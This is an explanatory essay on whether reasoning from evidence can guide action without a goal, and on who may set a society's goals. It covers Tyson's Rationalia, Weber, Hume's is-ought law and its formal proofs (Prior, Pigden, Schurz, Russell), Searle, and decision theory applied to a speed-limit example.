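# Whether reasoning needs goals before it can guide action, and who should set a society's goals

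## The question and the terms it needs

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what it requires. On one common view, observation and careful inference can show what will happen if we act in a certain way, but reaching a decision also requires a goal, or at least some standard for ranking the possible results. This raises the political question of whose goals should guide a government, since it acts for millions of people who want different things.

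A minor internet controversy raised both problems. On 29 June 2016 the American astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson proposed on Twitter a virtual country named Rationalia, whose entire constitution would be "All policy shall be based on the weight of evidence." The tweet collected more than ten thousand likes within a few hours, according to the Washington Examiner (2016). Tyson later explained on the Hayden Planetarium's website that the idea came from a cocktail reception at a science festival in the Canary Islands, where a marketing executive, Taylor Milsal, suggested a "Rational Land" and the physicist Brian Cox contributed the constitution. The proposal was therefore at least half a joke, but the press took it seriously and mostly hated it.

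### The objection

Some of the critics worried that experts could be wrong. The sociologist Jeffrey Guhin, writing in Slate (2016), listed phrenology, eugenics and scientific racism, all of which respected scientists once supported. That worry is serious, but a defender of Rationalia can reply that the country would need better evidence and more checking. Better evidence would not answer the other main complaint, that people can agree on all the facts and still not know what a policy is for.

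Trent Horn, a Catholic apologist, gave a good example in Strange Notions' *Neil DeGrasse Tyson Shows Why Science Can't Build a Utopia*. Suppose Rationalia's transport authority has to write rules for driverless cars. A car is about to hit ten pedestrians and can avoid them only by swerving into a wall, which will probably kill a passenger. The authority could require every car to save as many lives as possible, or it could respect buyers' liberty by letting them choose the programming, and accept more deaths. Officials on the two sides might agree on all the numbers. Horn also cited a survey of about 2,000 people, in which 76 percent thought the life-saving programming more moral and 81 percent would not buy a car that had it. The survey is good evidence of what people think, but it doesn't settle which rule the authority should choose.

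The Humanist's *Neil deGrasse Tyson’s #Rationalia* raised the same objection from the secular side. It used economists' distinction between positive statements (facts) and normative ones (value judgements), and asked what happens when the evidence supports several policies at once.

People can also use evidence effectively to pursue a bad goal. In Popular Science's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Doubles Down On Rationalia*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton reported that North Carolina's legislature commissioned a study of voting habits by race and used it in 2013 to write voting restrictions that targeted African Americans. A federal court struck them down in July 2016. If Atherton's account is right, the legislators had relevant data and used it competently, but their goal was wrong.

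The most careful of these critics is probably Marko Kovic, in *Neil deGrasse Tyson’s “Rationalia” works as a thought experiment*. He separates epistemic rationality, holding beliefs for good reasons, from instrumental rationality, taking suitable means to one's goals. The two can conflict. For example, a campaign that falsely promised vaccinated people more sexual partners might raise vaccination rates. Rationalia's slogan is about well-founded belief, but Kovic points out that Tyson's examples of policy-making are all about whether a policy achieves its purpose. That test alone is far too easy to pass. Someone could propose a law whose stated goal is to become law, and it would succeed as soon as it was enacted. The example is silly, but it shows that a test of means gives no grounds for rejecting a goal.

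### Tyson's reply

On 7 August 2016, Tyson answered the many critics who had asked where Rationalia would get its morals. He noted that the US Bill of Rights doesn't discuss morals either, and said that morals have changed over time, typically because people analysed the effects of an older moral rule in the light of new knowledge. He added that Rationalia could set up an "Office of Morality", where people would propose and debate moral codes. Which codes the citizens would embrace is, he wrote, "itself, a research project".

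Tyson's remark about the Bill of Rights does little to support his argument. His own example, the Third Amendment, keeps the military from lodging soldiers in private homes. Such a rule expresses a judgement about what matters even if it doesn't contain the word "moral".

In one of his examples, anyone who wants to introduce capital punishment in Rationalia must propose a reason. If the reason is to deter murder, researchers find out whether executions deter murder, and if they don't, the proposal fails. This is a sensible procedure, and it works because the proposer has supplied a goal at the start. If executions do deter murder, a citizen who thinks the state may never kill a prisoner has learned something, but the finding doesn't show that she was wrong. Nor would a finding of no deterrence count against a citizen who wants executions as retribution, because that reason doesn't depend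 on deterrence.

The case of art in schools has the same problem. Tyson would have researchers ask whether art makes people more creative, and then whether creativity is good for society, and he calls both questions testable. The first clearly is, but the second can be tested only after someone decides what counts as good for a society (income, happiness, fine paintings), which was the question in dispute.

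Researchers in the project on moral codes can find out which codes Rationalians embrace, but to get a policy from that finding, they must add that policy ought to follow what citizens embrace. Many people would accept this addition, but it's a substantial claim about who should set the goals, and no survey of citizens' codes could establish it. Tyson doesn't seem fully committed to it. He says that countries do not always get morality right, and mentions the decades in which the US Constitution allowed slavery. If a country can get morality wrong, then getting it right must mean something other than matching what its citizens currently embrace.

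Tyson's proposal can be read more charitably. In *Rationalia, USA*, the mathematician Daniel Litt suspected that Tyson knew people must decide what is good before they try to achieve it, and thought this too obvious to mention. On this reading, Tyson only wanted to make a rule of what American agencies already did, which was to generate data and analysis for policy-makers. (They do less of it now. In *The System for Using Evidence to Improve Federal Programs Has Been Gutted*, LS (2026), a former head of a federal evaluation office, reports that much of the system for testing government programmes is gone.) This version of Rationalia is hard to object to. The blog Synapses made a similar defence, arguing that one can want evidence behind every policy without wanting a society of people who are all logic and no emotion. But this version leaves the choice of goals outside the proposal, so somebody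 still has to say how that choice gets made.

### Two questions

The first question is whether reasoning from observations can guide action without a goal. The second is who may choose a goal that many people must live with.

It's easy to slide from one point to the other. Erik Angner, a philosopher who wrote about the slogan "follow the science" during the Covid-19 pandemic, makes both and mostly keeps them separate. He discusses a group of eight professors of medicine and biomedical science whom the Swedish academy of sciences convened in 2020 and asked to keep a scientific focus. Their report, in November 2021, concluded that the government should have promptly made facemasks compulsory indoors outside the home. Angner does not object to masks. He thinks the case for them gets stronger when the values behind it are stated openly, since a mask is a small burden, fairly evenly spread, that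 prevents illness and death. Lockdowns, which the group also favoured, impose large burdens very unevenly, and he thinks discussing values openly makes the case for them harder to accept. For both measures, the professors needed a view about which burdens are acceptable, which they could not get from medicine.

Angner adds that a professor of medicine has no special expertise about values, and that public policy must respond to the values of the people it governs. This further claim needs its own argument, because one could agree that every recommendation rests on values and still want doctors or philosophers to supply them. Conversely, if someone discovered the right goals by reasoning alone, they would still need to explain why they may impose those goals on other people.

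The question about reasoning needs splitting again, because people who say that "you need a goal first" are making three claims at once:

1. **A decision needs a goal.** Angner's example is rain. A forecast doesn't settle whether to carry an umbrella; a person who concludes that she should take one also has some preference for staying dry. Many philosophers generalise this into instrumentalism, the view that all reasons for action are reasons about means to ends. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes it as the default view in contemporary philosophy and also as a much-refuted one.
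2. **Someone has to state the goal.** Hardly anyone who picks up an umbrella announces a wish to stay dry. Governments may be different, since other people have to check their decisions, and Tyson's procedure for capital punishment can't begin until the proposer names a reason.
3. **The goal has to come before the reasoning.** Litt treats this as obvious. Yet a school board might fund an art programme for no very clear reason, watch what it does for the pupils, and only then work out what it wants from such programmes.

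Someone can accept the claim about umbrellas and reject the other two. Much of the disagreement over whether reasoning "needs goals" is probably about which of these three claims is meant.

### Terms

The examples in this table all concern a town council that is considering a lower speed limit on the road past a school.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive claim | A claim about how things are, were or will be | "A lower limit would prevent two injuries a year." |
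| Normative claim | A claim about what ought to be done or what is good | "The council ought to lower the limit." |
| Goal (also end, objective) | A state of affairs that an agent or a society tries to bring about | No child gets hurt on the road. |
| Value | A standard for ranking outcomes as better or worse | Preventing an injury matters more than saving drivers a minute. |
| Means | An action that someone takes because it helps to bring about a goal | Lowering the limit |
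| Theoretical reasoning | Reasoning about what is the case, and why | Estimating the effect of a lower limit from accident records |
| Practical reasoning | Reasoning about what to do | Working out whether to lower the limit |
| Legitimacy | The standing that makes it permissible for a person or body to make binding decisions for others | The elected council may set the limit. A resident who puts up her own sign may not, even if her number is better. |

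Values differ from goals in that they can rank outcomes that fall short of a goal. For example, a council whose only goal is that no child gets hurt has no way to choose between two measures if children would still get hurt under both.

The line between theoretical and practical reasoning is less clean than it looks in the table. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe two main ways to draw it. On the more familiar view, theoretical reasoning is about explaining and predicting, while practical reasoning is about what one ought to do, so only practical reasoning is normative. On the other view, which they think is arguably better, both are normative, because theoretical reasoning is about what we ought to believe and practical reasoning is about what we ought to do. If the second view is right, Rationalia's appeal to "the weight of evidence" already contains a standard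 for belief, and the gap the critics pointed to is between two kinds of "ought".

Wallace and Kiesewetter also describe how beliefs and intentions differ when they don't match the world. Someone who believes she has been shopping should drop the belief if she finds that she hasn't, but someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday, and notices that she hasn't been yet, should keep the intention and go to the shop. Goals are like intentions in this way, so finding out that children still get hurt on the road is no reason for the council to give up wanting them safe.

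"Legitimacy" has two senses in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that social scientists often use it descriptively, to mean that people believe a government has authority over them. Philosophers more often use it normatively, to mean that a government actually has the right to rule or is justified in using force. The table uses the normative sense. Legitimacy in this sense is different from getting things right. For John Rawls, the American political philosopher, institutions can be legitimate and still unjust.

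### Plato and Weber

The encyclopedia article *Reason, Practical and Theoretical* credits Socrates with inventing the problem by asking whether reasoning could guide action at all. His pupil Plato was confident that it could. He thought knowledge of the good could guide action, and in the *Republic* he wanted philosophers who had gained that knowledge to lead everyone else.

The classic denial came from the German sociologist Max Weber, in a lecture to students in Munich on 7 November 1917 (date from Tribe (2018), *Max Weber's "Science as a Vocation"*). In the published lecture, *Science as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) took up Tolstoy's complaint that science is meaningless because it does not answer the only important question, what we should do and how we should live. Weber thought it indisputable that science gives no answer. Doctors assume that they should preserve life and reduce suffering,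 and can find out how, but whether a particular life is worth living is not a medical question. Legal scholars can work out which rule will produce a given result, but not whether there should be law.

Weber still left reasoning a good deal to do. A scholar can show someone which means her position would require, and she may find them unacceptable. He can also show her the side effects, and which ultimate commitments her position fits and which it conflicts with. Weber remarked that engineers work out means and side effects all the time, though they are usually given the goal.

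Weber went further and held, less convincingly, that ultimate values are in irreconcilable conflict, like warring gods, so each person simply has to choose which to serve. That doesn't follow from the limits of science, because some other kind of reasoning might settle a conflict of values even if no experiment can. The lecture is also about individual choice, and it offers no procedure for a country whose citizens have chosen different values. Even for the narrower claim about science, Weber gave more illustration than proof. The best-known attempt at a proof is David Hume's eighteenth-century remark about "is" and "ought".

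## Why facts alone do not entail what ought to be done

Hume's remark about "is" and "ought" is the last paragraph of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (book 3, part 1, section 1). He spends most of the section arguing for a broader claim, that people cannot tell virtue from vice by reason alone. He then complains that other writers on morality start with the existence of God, or with observations about human affairs, and write only about what is or is not so, until suddenly every sentence has an "ought" or an "ought not" in it. He thinks they owe their readers an explanation, because "ought" expresses something new, and it seems to him "altogether inconceivable" that anyone could deduce it from sentences of such a different kind.

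Philosophers have since turned the complaint into Hume's law, the thesis that no set of purely descriptive premises entails a normative conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion, and the argument is valid, if the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are all true. The fact that a lower speed limit would prevent two injuries a year doesn't entail that the council ought to lower the limit. Adding the premise that the council ought to do whatever prevents injuries makes the argument valid, but that premise is normative. Religious arguments have the same gap. Pigden (1989) points out in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* that "God commands that I do X" entails "I ought to do X" only with the further premise that I ought to do what God commands.

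Hume didn't prove the law. He seems to have relied on the old idea that the conclusion of a valid argument can't contain anything that wasn't already in the premises. Pigden suspects that he was thinking of syllogisms (all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal), where every term in the conclusion comes from the premises. The law is true for syllogisms, but logic contains other valid forms of argument, and some of them pose problems for the law.

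### Prior's dilemma

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's law in a 1949 book but later changed his mind. *The autonomy of ethics* (Prior, 1960) gives several arguments that seem to get from "is" to "ought" by logic alone. The best known, slightly simplified, is about tea.

> Tea 1: Tea-drinking is common in England. Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

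This is valid, because "A" always entails "A or B", whatever B happens to be. Now compare another argument.

> Tea 2: Tea-drinking is not common in England. Either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot. Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, since it rules out one of two options and keeps the other. It has a false premise, but validity only requires that the premises, if true, would guarantee the conclusion.

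Both arguments contain the same "either ... or" sentence. If that sentence is normative, Tea 1 goes from a descriptive premise to a normative conclusion, and Hume's law is false. If it isn't normative, Tea 2 goes from two descriptive premises to an obviously normative conclusion, and Hume's law is again false.

Most people feel that this is a trick. J. M. Shorter, a colleague of Prior's, complained in 1961 that such conclusions are useless to anyone who wants to decide what to do. He was right about Prior's examples, but he had no proof that every counterexample would be useless in the same way. Another response restricts the law to simple conclusions of the form "X ought to do Y". Singer (2015) shows in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap* that this leaves out too much. The restricted law would let someone deduce from facts alone that either Jane ought to have soup or Ange ought to buy bread, which the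 law should surely forbid.

### Pigden's hedgehogs and Schurz's theorem

Pigden noticed that Prior's trick has nothing to do with ethics. "Tea-drinking is common in England" also entails "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", yet nobody concludes that facts about hedgehogs can be deduced from facts about tea. The argument stays valid if "heroes" replaces "hedgehogs", because its validity does not depend on that word.

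Pigden calls a word in the conclusion of a valid argument vacuous if replacing it throughout the conclusion with any other word of the same grammatical type leaves the argument valid. He proves that a non-logical word is always vacuous if it appears in the conclusion but not in the premises. Suppose "hedgehog" appears only in the conclusion, and replacing it with "hero" could make the conclusion false while the premises stayed true. The meaning of "hedgehog" doesn't affect whether the premises are true, so we could reinterpret it to mean hero. The original argument would then have true premises and a false conclusion, so it was never valid.

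Applied to "ought", this gives the amended law that we cannot derive a non-vacuous "ought" from an "is". In Tea 1 the "ought" is vacuous, because the argument remains valid if we change "ought to be shot" to "ought *not* to be shot". In Tea 2 the "ought" is not vacuous, but it was already in a premise.

The proof only covers non-logical words, so Pigden has to say that "ought" is one. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, treats it as a logical word with rules of its own. In most such systems, it's a theorem that nobody both ought to do something and ought not to do it. Theorems follow from any premises, including factual premises about tea, and the "ought" in this theorem can't be freely replaced with other words.

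Pigden answers that deontic logic is a mistake. One of his examples is Martin Luther, who held that everything happens necessarily, because God foreknows it, and that God still forbids some of what people do. On this view, people can have obligations they are unable to meet. Pigden doesn't find the view sensible, but he thinks logic alone can't refute it. Luther's example is a good reason to doubt that "ought implies can" is a law of logic, but a weaker reason to give up deontic logic altogether, and Singer would rather keep it.

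The philosopher Gerhard Schurz kept it too. In *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997), he treated "ought" as a logical word and examined the words that come after it. Pigden illustrates the result in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*. Suppose some set of facts entailed "If power necessarily corrupts, we ought to eschew power". By Schurz's theorem, the same facts would also entail "If power necessarily corrupts, we ought *not* to eschew power". So we cannot deduce from facts an "ought" that favors an action over its opposite.

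The theorem fails if the logic includes bridge principles such as "ought implies can", which link what is the case with what ought to be. Schurz proved a weaker result for the most plausible of these principles. Under them, the facts entail that something ought to be so only if they also entail that it *is* so, and such an entailment gives little help in deciding what to do.

### Russell's proof

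In the article *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), the philosopher Gillian Russell gave a proof that keeps deontic logic and, unlike Schurz's, doesn't require an agreed list of normative words to start from. She developed the proof in her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023).

The proof uses models. A model is a miniature description of how things might be, with enough detail to make every sentence of a formal language true or false. Russell's models for "ought" have four parts:

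- a set of possible worlds, or complete ways that things could be
- one world that counts as the actual one
- a group of one or more worlds that count as ideal (Russell's word is "superb")
- a record of which basic sentences are true at which worlds

"It ought to be that p" is true in a model if p is true at every ideal world. "It may be that p" is true if p is true at some ideal world.

Changing which worlds count as ideal can change whether an "ought" sentence is true without changing any facts about the actual world. For example, a model might have just two worlds, A and B, with tea-drinking common in England in both. In A, the actual world, the New Zealanders are safe, and in B someone has shot them all. "Every New Zealander ought to be shot" is true if B is the only ideal world and false if A is. "Tea-drinking is common in England" is true in either case, because its truth depends only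 on what happens in the actual world.

Russell turns this into a definition. A sentence is normative if there is at least one model where it is true and some switch would make it false. If no switch can ever do this, the sentence is descriptive. The same test applies to a set of premises taken together. Her version of Hume's law is then:

*Descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion, unless every switch of every model of the premises leaves the conclusion true.*

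To prove it, suppose that the "unless" clause doesn't hold. Then there is a model in which the premises are all true and a switch makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they stay true after the switch. Because the premises can be true while the conclusion is false, they don't entail the conclusion.

In a model where hardly anyone in England drinks tea and the ideal worlds are exactly those in which the New Zealanders get shot, both premises of Tea 2 are true, but a switch can make the "either ... or" premise false. The premises of Tea 2 are therefore normative when taken together, so the argument already has an "ought" in its premises. The same model shows that the conclusion of Tea 1 is normative. But Tea 1 has the premise that tea is common, and as long as that's true, no switch can make its "either ... or" conclusion false. Tea 1 therefore falls under the "unless"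 clause.

That clause makes the theorem very weak as a prohibition. Leaving the ideal worlds as they are also counts as a switch, so descriptive premises satisfy the clause in exactly those cases where they entail the conclusion. The theorem is more informative stated the other way round, as the claim that if descriptive premises entail a conclusion, then, given those premises, the conclusion is true whichever worlds are ideal. Facts alone therefore can't entail the recommendations people argue about, which hold on one standard of what is ideal and fail on another.

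Russell also shows that similar exceptions occur outside ethics. Sentences without the word "I" don't normally entail sentences about me, but "Everything is made of atoms" entails "I am made of atoms". Claims that don't mention the future don't normally entail claims about it, but if something must always be so, it will be so tomorrow. She uses one general theorem to prove such barriers for five sorts of conclusion, including universal claims and claims about what must be the case.

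The most practically important exception concerns impossibility. If no possible world contains a town with no road injuries next year, then no ideal world does either, and it's false that the council ought to prevent every injury. George Mavrodes used this sort of case against Hume's law in 1964. On Russell's account the inference is valid, so facts can entail that the council has no obligation to do something. But the inference holds whatever standard is used to choose the ideal worlds, so it doesn't help the council choose between two things it can do.

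### Vranas's objection

Russell's definition took this form because an earlier one failed. Restall and Russell (2010) set a stricter test in *Barriers to Implication*, under which a sentence is normative only if *every* model where it is true has some variation that makes it false. Prior's "either ... or" sentence is neither descriptive nor normative on that test, which removes the dilemma without an "unless" clause.

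Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, pointed out that the stricter test excludes far too much. "Every citizen ought to vote" means that each person either isn't a citizen or ought to vote. It has the same form as the tea sentence, so it isn't normative by the test and the 2010 law doesn't apply to it, even though it is clearly a moral claim. Vranas also objected that, in a language that can express necessity, "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", because what is true at every world is true at the ideal ones.

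Russell accepted both points. She relaxed the test to require at least one model instead of every model, which makes "Every citizen ought to vote" normative, and she added the "unless" clause to deal with necessity and with Tea 1. The clause also handles an awkward example that Vranas discusses, in which "No one is a citizen" entails both "Every citizen ought to vote" and "Every citizen ought to murder". The revision seems to answer him completely. Pigden (2025), who has a rival proof, agrees, writing in a review of *Barriers to Entailment* that the new version "triumphantly" resolves the technical problems.

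### Other routes across the gap

Prior's arguments were purely formal. Other philosophers have tried to cross the gap with arguments that depend on what particular words mean.

John Searle, an American philosopher, made the most famous attempt in 1964, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*. He went from a fact about speech to an "ought" in five steps:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
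2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

Searle added premises, for instance that Jones is speaking seriously and that nothing more important overrides the promise, and he maintained that none was a moral principle. He thought that promising just is taking on an obligation, so anyone who admits that Jones promised has admitted that Jones is obliged.

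Critics such as the English philosopher R. M. Hare replied that Searle had tacitly assumed a commitment to the institution of promising. Their point is clearer with a less attractive institution. In a society that practises duelling, a man who accepts a challenge has placed himself under an obligation to turn up and shoot. That is true as a report of the rules of duelling, but it doesn't follow that he ought to shoot anybody. The same applies to Jones's promise. If "obligation" only means what the rules of promising require, step 5 needs the extra premise that people ought to follow those rules. If it means a real obligation, step 3 is already a normative claim. Searle may still be right about what makes obligations exist. Pigden takes him to be suggesting that facts about human institutions make some moral judgements true, which is compatible with Hume's law.

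Words like "cruel" raise a different problem because they seem to describe and evaluate at once. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called such concepts thick. The facts guide our use of them, and calling an act cruel normally gives people a reason not to do it. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that we can't split "cruel" into "causes great suffering" and a separate judgment that this is bad, because we have to understand the word's evaluative point to apply it correctly. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but weren't normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to ruin her talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain.

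If Putnam is right, it's often impossible to sort ordinary sentences into descriptive and normative ones, which limits how far anyone can apply Hume's law to real arguments. But that doesn't let anyone derive an "ought" from facts alone. The argument from "He beat the dog for fun" to "That was cruel" to "He ought not to have done it" relies on a value in the first step if "cruel" already contains one, and in the second step if "cruel" only describes. The formal proofs can't show which reading is correct, because someone has to translate "cruel" into the formal language before the theorem applies.

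Singer discusses an artificial thick word, "flurg", which means to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. "Lauren is in front of children" then entails "Lauren ought not to flurg", which is a simple "ought" sentence. But this only means that Lauren ought not to do whatever she ought not to do in front of children, and she would still need to find out what that is.

*Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap* (Maitzen, 1998) gives an argument that is harder to dismiss. Its first premise is that some ethical sentences are true. Its second is that either no ethical sentence is true, or torturing babies just for fun is wrong. It follows that torturing babies just for fun is wrong. Maitzen denies that the second premise is ethical, partly because it would be true even if there were no moral truths. But the argument has the same form as Tea 2 and a similar weakness. Someone who accepts that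 there are moral truths can check the second premise only by working out whether torturing babies for fun is wrong.

Naturalists about value hold that some moral claims are true and that ordinary facts, such as facts about pleasure or human flourishing, are enough to make them true. Pigden argues that Hume's law does not refute this view, although he rejects it himself because he thinks that all positive moral claims are false. Water is H2O, but people had to discover this and could not have deduced "This is H2O" from "This is water" by logic alone. Goodness might be identical with some natural property in the same way. Hume himself made such identifications. He defined virtue as whatever gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and then treated it as a matter of fact which qualities have that effect.

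Oddie (2017), in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism, Autonomy and Entanglement*, holds instead that naturalism does imply that natural propositions entail normative ones. The disagreement is probably about what "entail" means. If goodness just is pleasure, then pleasure cannot exist without goodness, so in one sense pleasure entails goodness. But the link isn't a truth of logic, and anyone who argues from pleasure to goodness still has to state and defend it. No naturalist has yet defended "goodness is pleasure" as successfully as chemists defended "water is H2O", with experiments that nearly everyone came to accept.

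### What the law leaves open

People often conclude that values are just opinions because values can't be derived from facts. Non-cognitivism is a more careful version of this view. It holds that moral judgements express emotions or prescribe actions, rather than state anything true or false. If moral judgements aren't statements of fact, that would explain why nobody can deduce them from statements of fact.

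We don't need non-cognitivism, the view that "ought" claims are neither true nor false, to explain why facts don't entail them. Claims about the past don't normally entail claims about the future either, and no one infers that forecasts are neither true nor false. Pigden once worried that Schurz's theorem might help non-cognitivists, since it seemed to depend on special features of "ought". Russell's general theorem makes that much less likely. The gap between facts and "ought" claims also doesn't show that values are arbitrary. A normative premise that we can't deduce from facts might still be true, and some people might have much better grounds for it than others.

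The law implies little about non-deductive support, as the comparison with the future also shows. The results of past drug trials don't entail that the drug will work tomorrow, but they are excellent evidence that it will. Facts might support moral conclusions in a similar way. The fact that a punishment causes agony certainly looks like a reason against it, whether or not anyone can turn that reason into a valid argument. Still, researchers can check a forecast by waiting, and moral conclusions have no equally uncontroversial test. A record of sound moral judgement can't provide one, because people have to make moral judgements to compile it.

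Hume's law is about normative premises, which aren't the same as goals. "The state may never kill a prisoner" can serve as the normative premise in an argument about capital punishment, although it restricts what the state may do and needn't be anybody's goal. Conversely, a statement of someone's goal isn't a normative premise. "The council wants no child to get hurt" and "Lowering the limit is the only way to achieve this" are both descriptive, so they don't entail that the council ought to lower the limit. Similarly, if a burglar wants to get into a house and the only way in is through the window, it doesn't follow that he ought to climb through it. In many deontic logics, the conclusion about the council does follow if the first premise is instead that the council *ought* to make sure that no child gets hurt, because one of the bridge principles that Schurz studied extends an "ought" from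 an end to the means it requires. Hume's law doesn't settle whether merely wanting something gives a person any reason to take the means to it, which is a question about practical rationality.

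## How much of a goal must be stated before a decision can be made

Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational, given what the chooser believes and wants. It has an exact version of the claim that evidence alone can't settle what to do. Its standard rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility:

> EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s), summed over every state s

Here *a* is an act and *s* is a state, meaning a way the world might be that the chooser can't control. P(s) is the probability of that state. The utility, u(a, s), is a number for how highly she ranks the outcome of doing *a* when the world is in state *s*.

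*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60 percent. Suppose one walker assigns a utility of 0 to getting wet, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 10 to staying dry with her hands free. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 to her whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. A second walker ranks the outcomes in the same order but assigns them utilities of 2, 4 and 8. Taking the umbrella is worth 4 to him and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so he should leave it at home.

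The two walkers agree about the forecast and about which outcomes are better, but relative to carrying things, getting wet bothers him less than it bothers her. With these numbers, she should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half, and he should take it only when the chance is above two thirds. A meteorologist can work out the chance of rain, but not how high it must be to justify taking an umbrella. If the forecast were 90 percent, both should take one, so their different thresholds wouldn't matter.

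Saying that evidence supplies P and the chooser supplies u is a slight simplification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for her region but must still judge whether to trust them and whether they apply to the day of her climb. Researchers can also gather evidence about u, by asking someone what she values or watching what she chooses. But their findings give nobody a reason to use her utilities instead of someone else's. This matters a great deal when a government is choosing for everyone, though hardly at all when she is choosing for herself.

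### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

Hardly anyone carries a list of utilities in her head. A theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 shows why she doesn't need one. It concerns preferences between gambles, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
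- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she also likes a gamble with B as a prize at least as much as the same gamble with A in its place.

The theorem is that someone's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if a utility function represents them, meaning that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but her preferences determine everything else about the numbers.

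For example, suppose she would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and to Bangkok than to Amsterdam. We offer her a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she finds the gamble as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Her preferences imply this number even though she has never thought about it. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* says that rational people "merely act as if" they maximize expected utility, and that they needn't have the concept.

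So someone can choose coherently without stating a goal, or even being aware of one. But the theorem gives little support to the claim that every decision serves a goal. The utilities come from her preferences, so we can't learn what she is after from the fact that she maximizes them. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that if we read people's preferences off their behaviour, we can interpret almost anything they do as maximizing utility. The four conditions also don't restrict what she prefers. The madman in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it, could have coherent preferences.

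Many people don't meet the conditions. The French economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with choices like these. The first is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is between a 34 percent chance of $2,400 and a 33 percent chance of $2,500. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first case and the chance of $2,500 in the second. No utility function fits both choices, because the second pair is the first pair with the same 66 percent chance of $2,400 removed from each side. Philosophers disagree about whether these people are irrational. But they do decide, and they can explain that a small risk of getting nothing seems worse when they could have had the money for sure.

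### Four lives or 300,000 hours

Suppose a county is considering lowering the speed limit on its main roads. Researchers expect the lower limit to save 4 lives and add 300,000 hours to drivers' travel time each year, and nobody disputes either figure. If nothing else matters, the lower limit is better if saving a life is worth more than 75,000 hours of drivers' time, and the county can't determine that from the road data.

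People can still reason about it. Seventy-five thousand hours is about eight and a half years, and someone who dies with forty years ahead of her loses about 350,000 hours. An hour of extra driving is also much better than an hour of being dead. These comparisons seem to favour the lower limit. But if drivers make 36 million trips a year, each trip takes only 30 seconds longer. Most people already accept tiny risks of death for tiny conveniences, such as when they cross a road to pick up money they dropped. Someone might reply that no number of 30-second delays can add up to something as bad as a death. All these arguments use facts, but each also relies on a view about how to compare large losses to a few people with small losses to many.

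The evidence affects how much the disagreement matters. To justify the limit, the county would have to value a life at 50,000 hours or more if the limit would save 6 lives, and at 150,000 or more if it would save 2. A councillor who values a life at 100,000 hours has good reason to pay for a better forecast. One who values it at a million can vote for the limit now, because it is worth adopting in either case.

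If the county rejects the limit, it acts as if a life were worth at most 75,000 hours, even if nobody on the council mentioned an exchange rate. We should be careful about this inference, since the councillors may have been thinking about something else, such as the next election. But leaving the exchange rate unstated can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the county already has a low limit on some other roads, which saves 4 lives a year but adds 800,000 hours of driving. If it dropped that limit and adopted the new one, it would save as many lives and give drivers back 500,000 hours. Councillors who consider each road separately could easily miss this.

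### Deciding without a full ranking

Nobody needs to know how many hours of travel time a life is worth to recommend that swap, because it is better for drivers and no worse for safety. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. But "every respect" covers only the values that someone thought to include. If the old limit also kept a village quiet, the swap no longer dominates, and the county has to compare quiet with travel time.

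Even when no option dominates, a very rough exchange rate may be enough. Suppose the county could also lower the limit a long way, which would save a fifth life but take another 600,000 hours.

| Option | Lives saved per year | Hours lost per year | Best if a life is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present limit | 0 | 0 | less than 75,000 hours |
| Lower it | 4 | 300,000 | 75,000 to 600,000 hours |
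| Lower it a long way | 5 | 900,000 | more than 600,000 hours |

A councillor who can say only that a life is worth between 100,000 and 500,000 hours knows how to vote, even though her goal is very vague.

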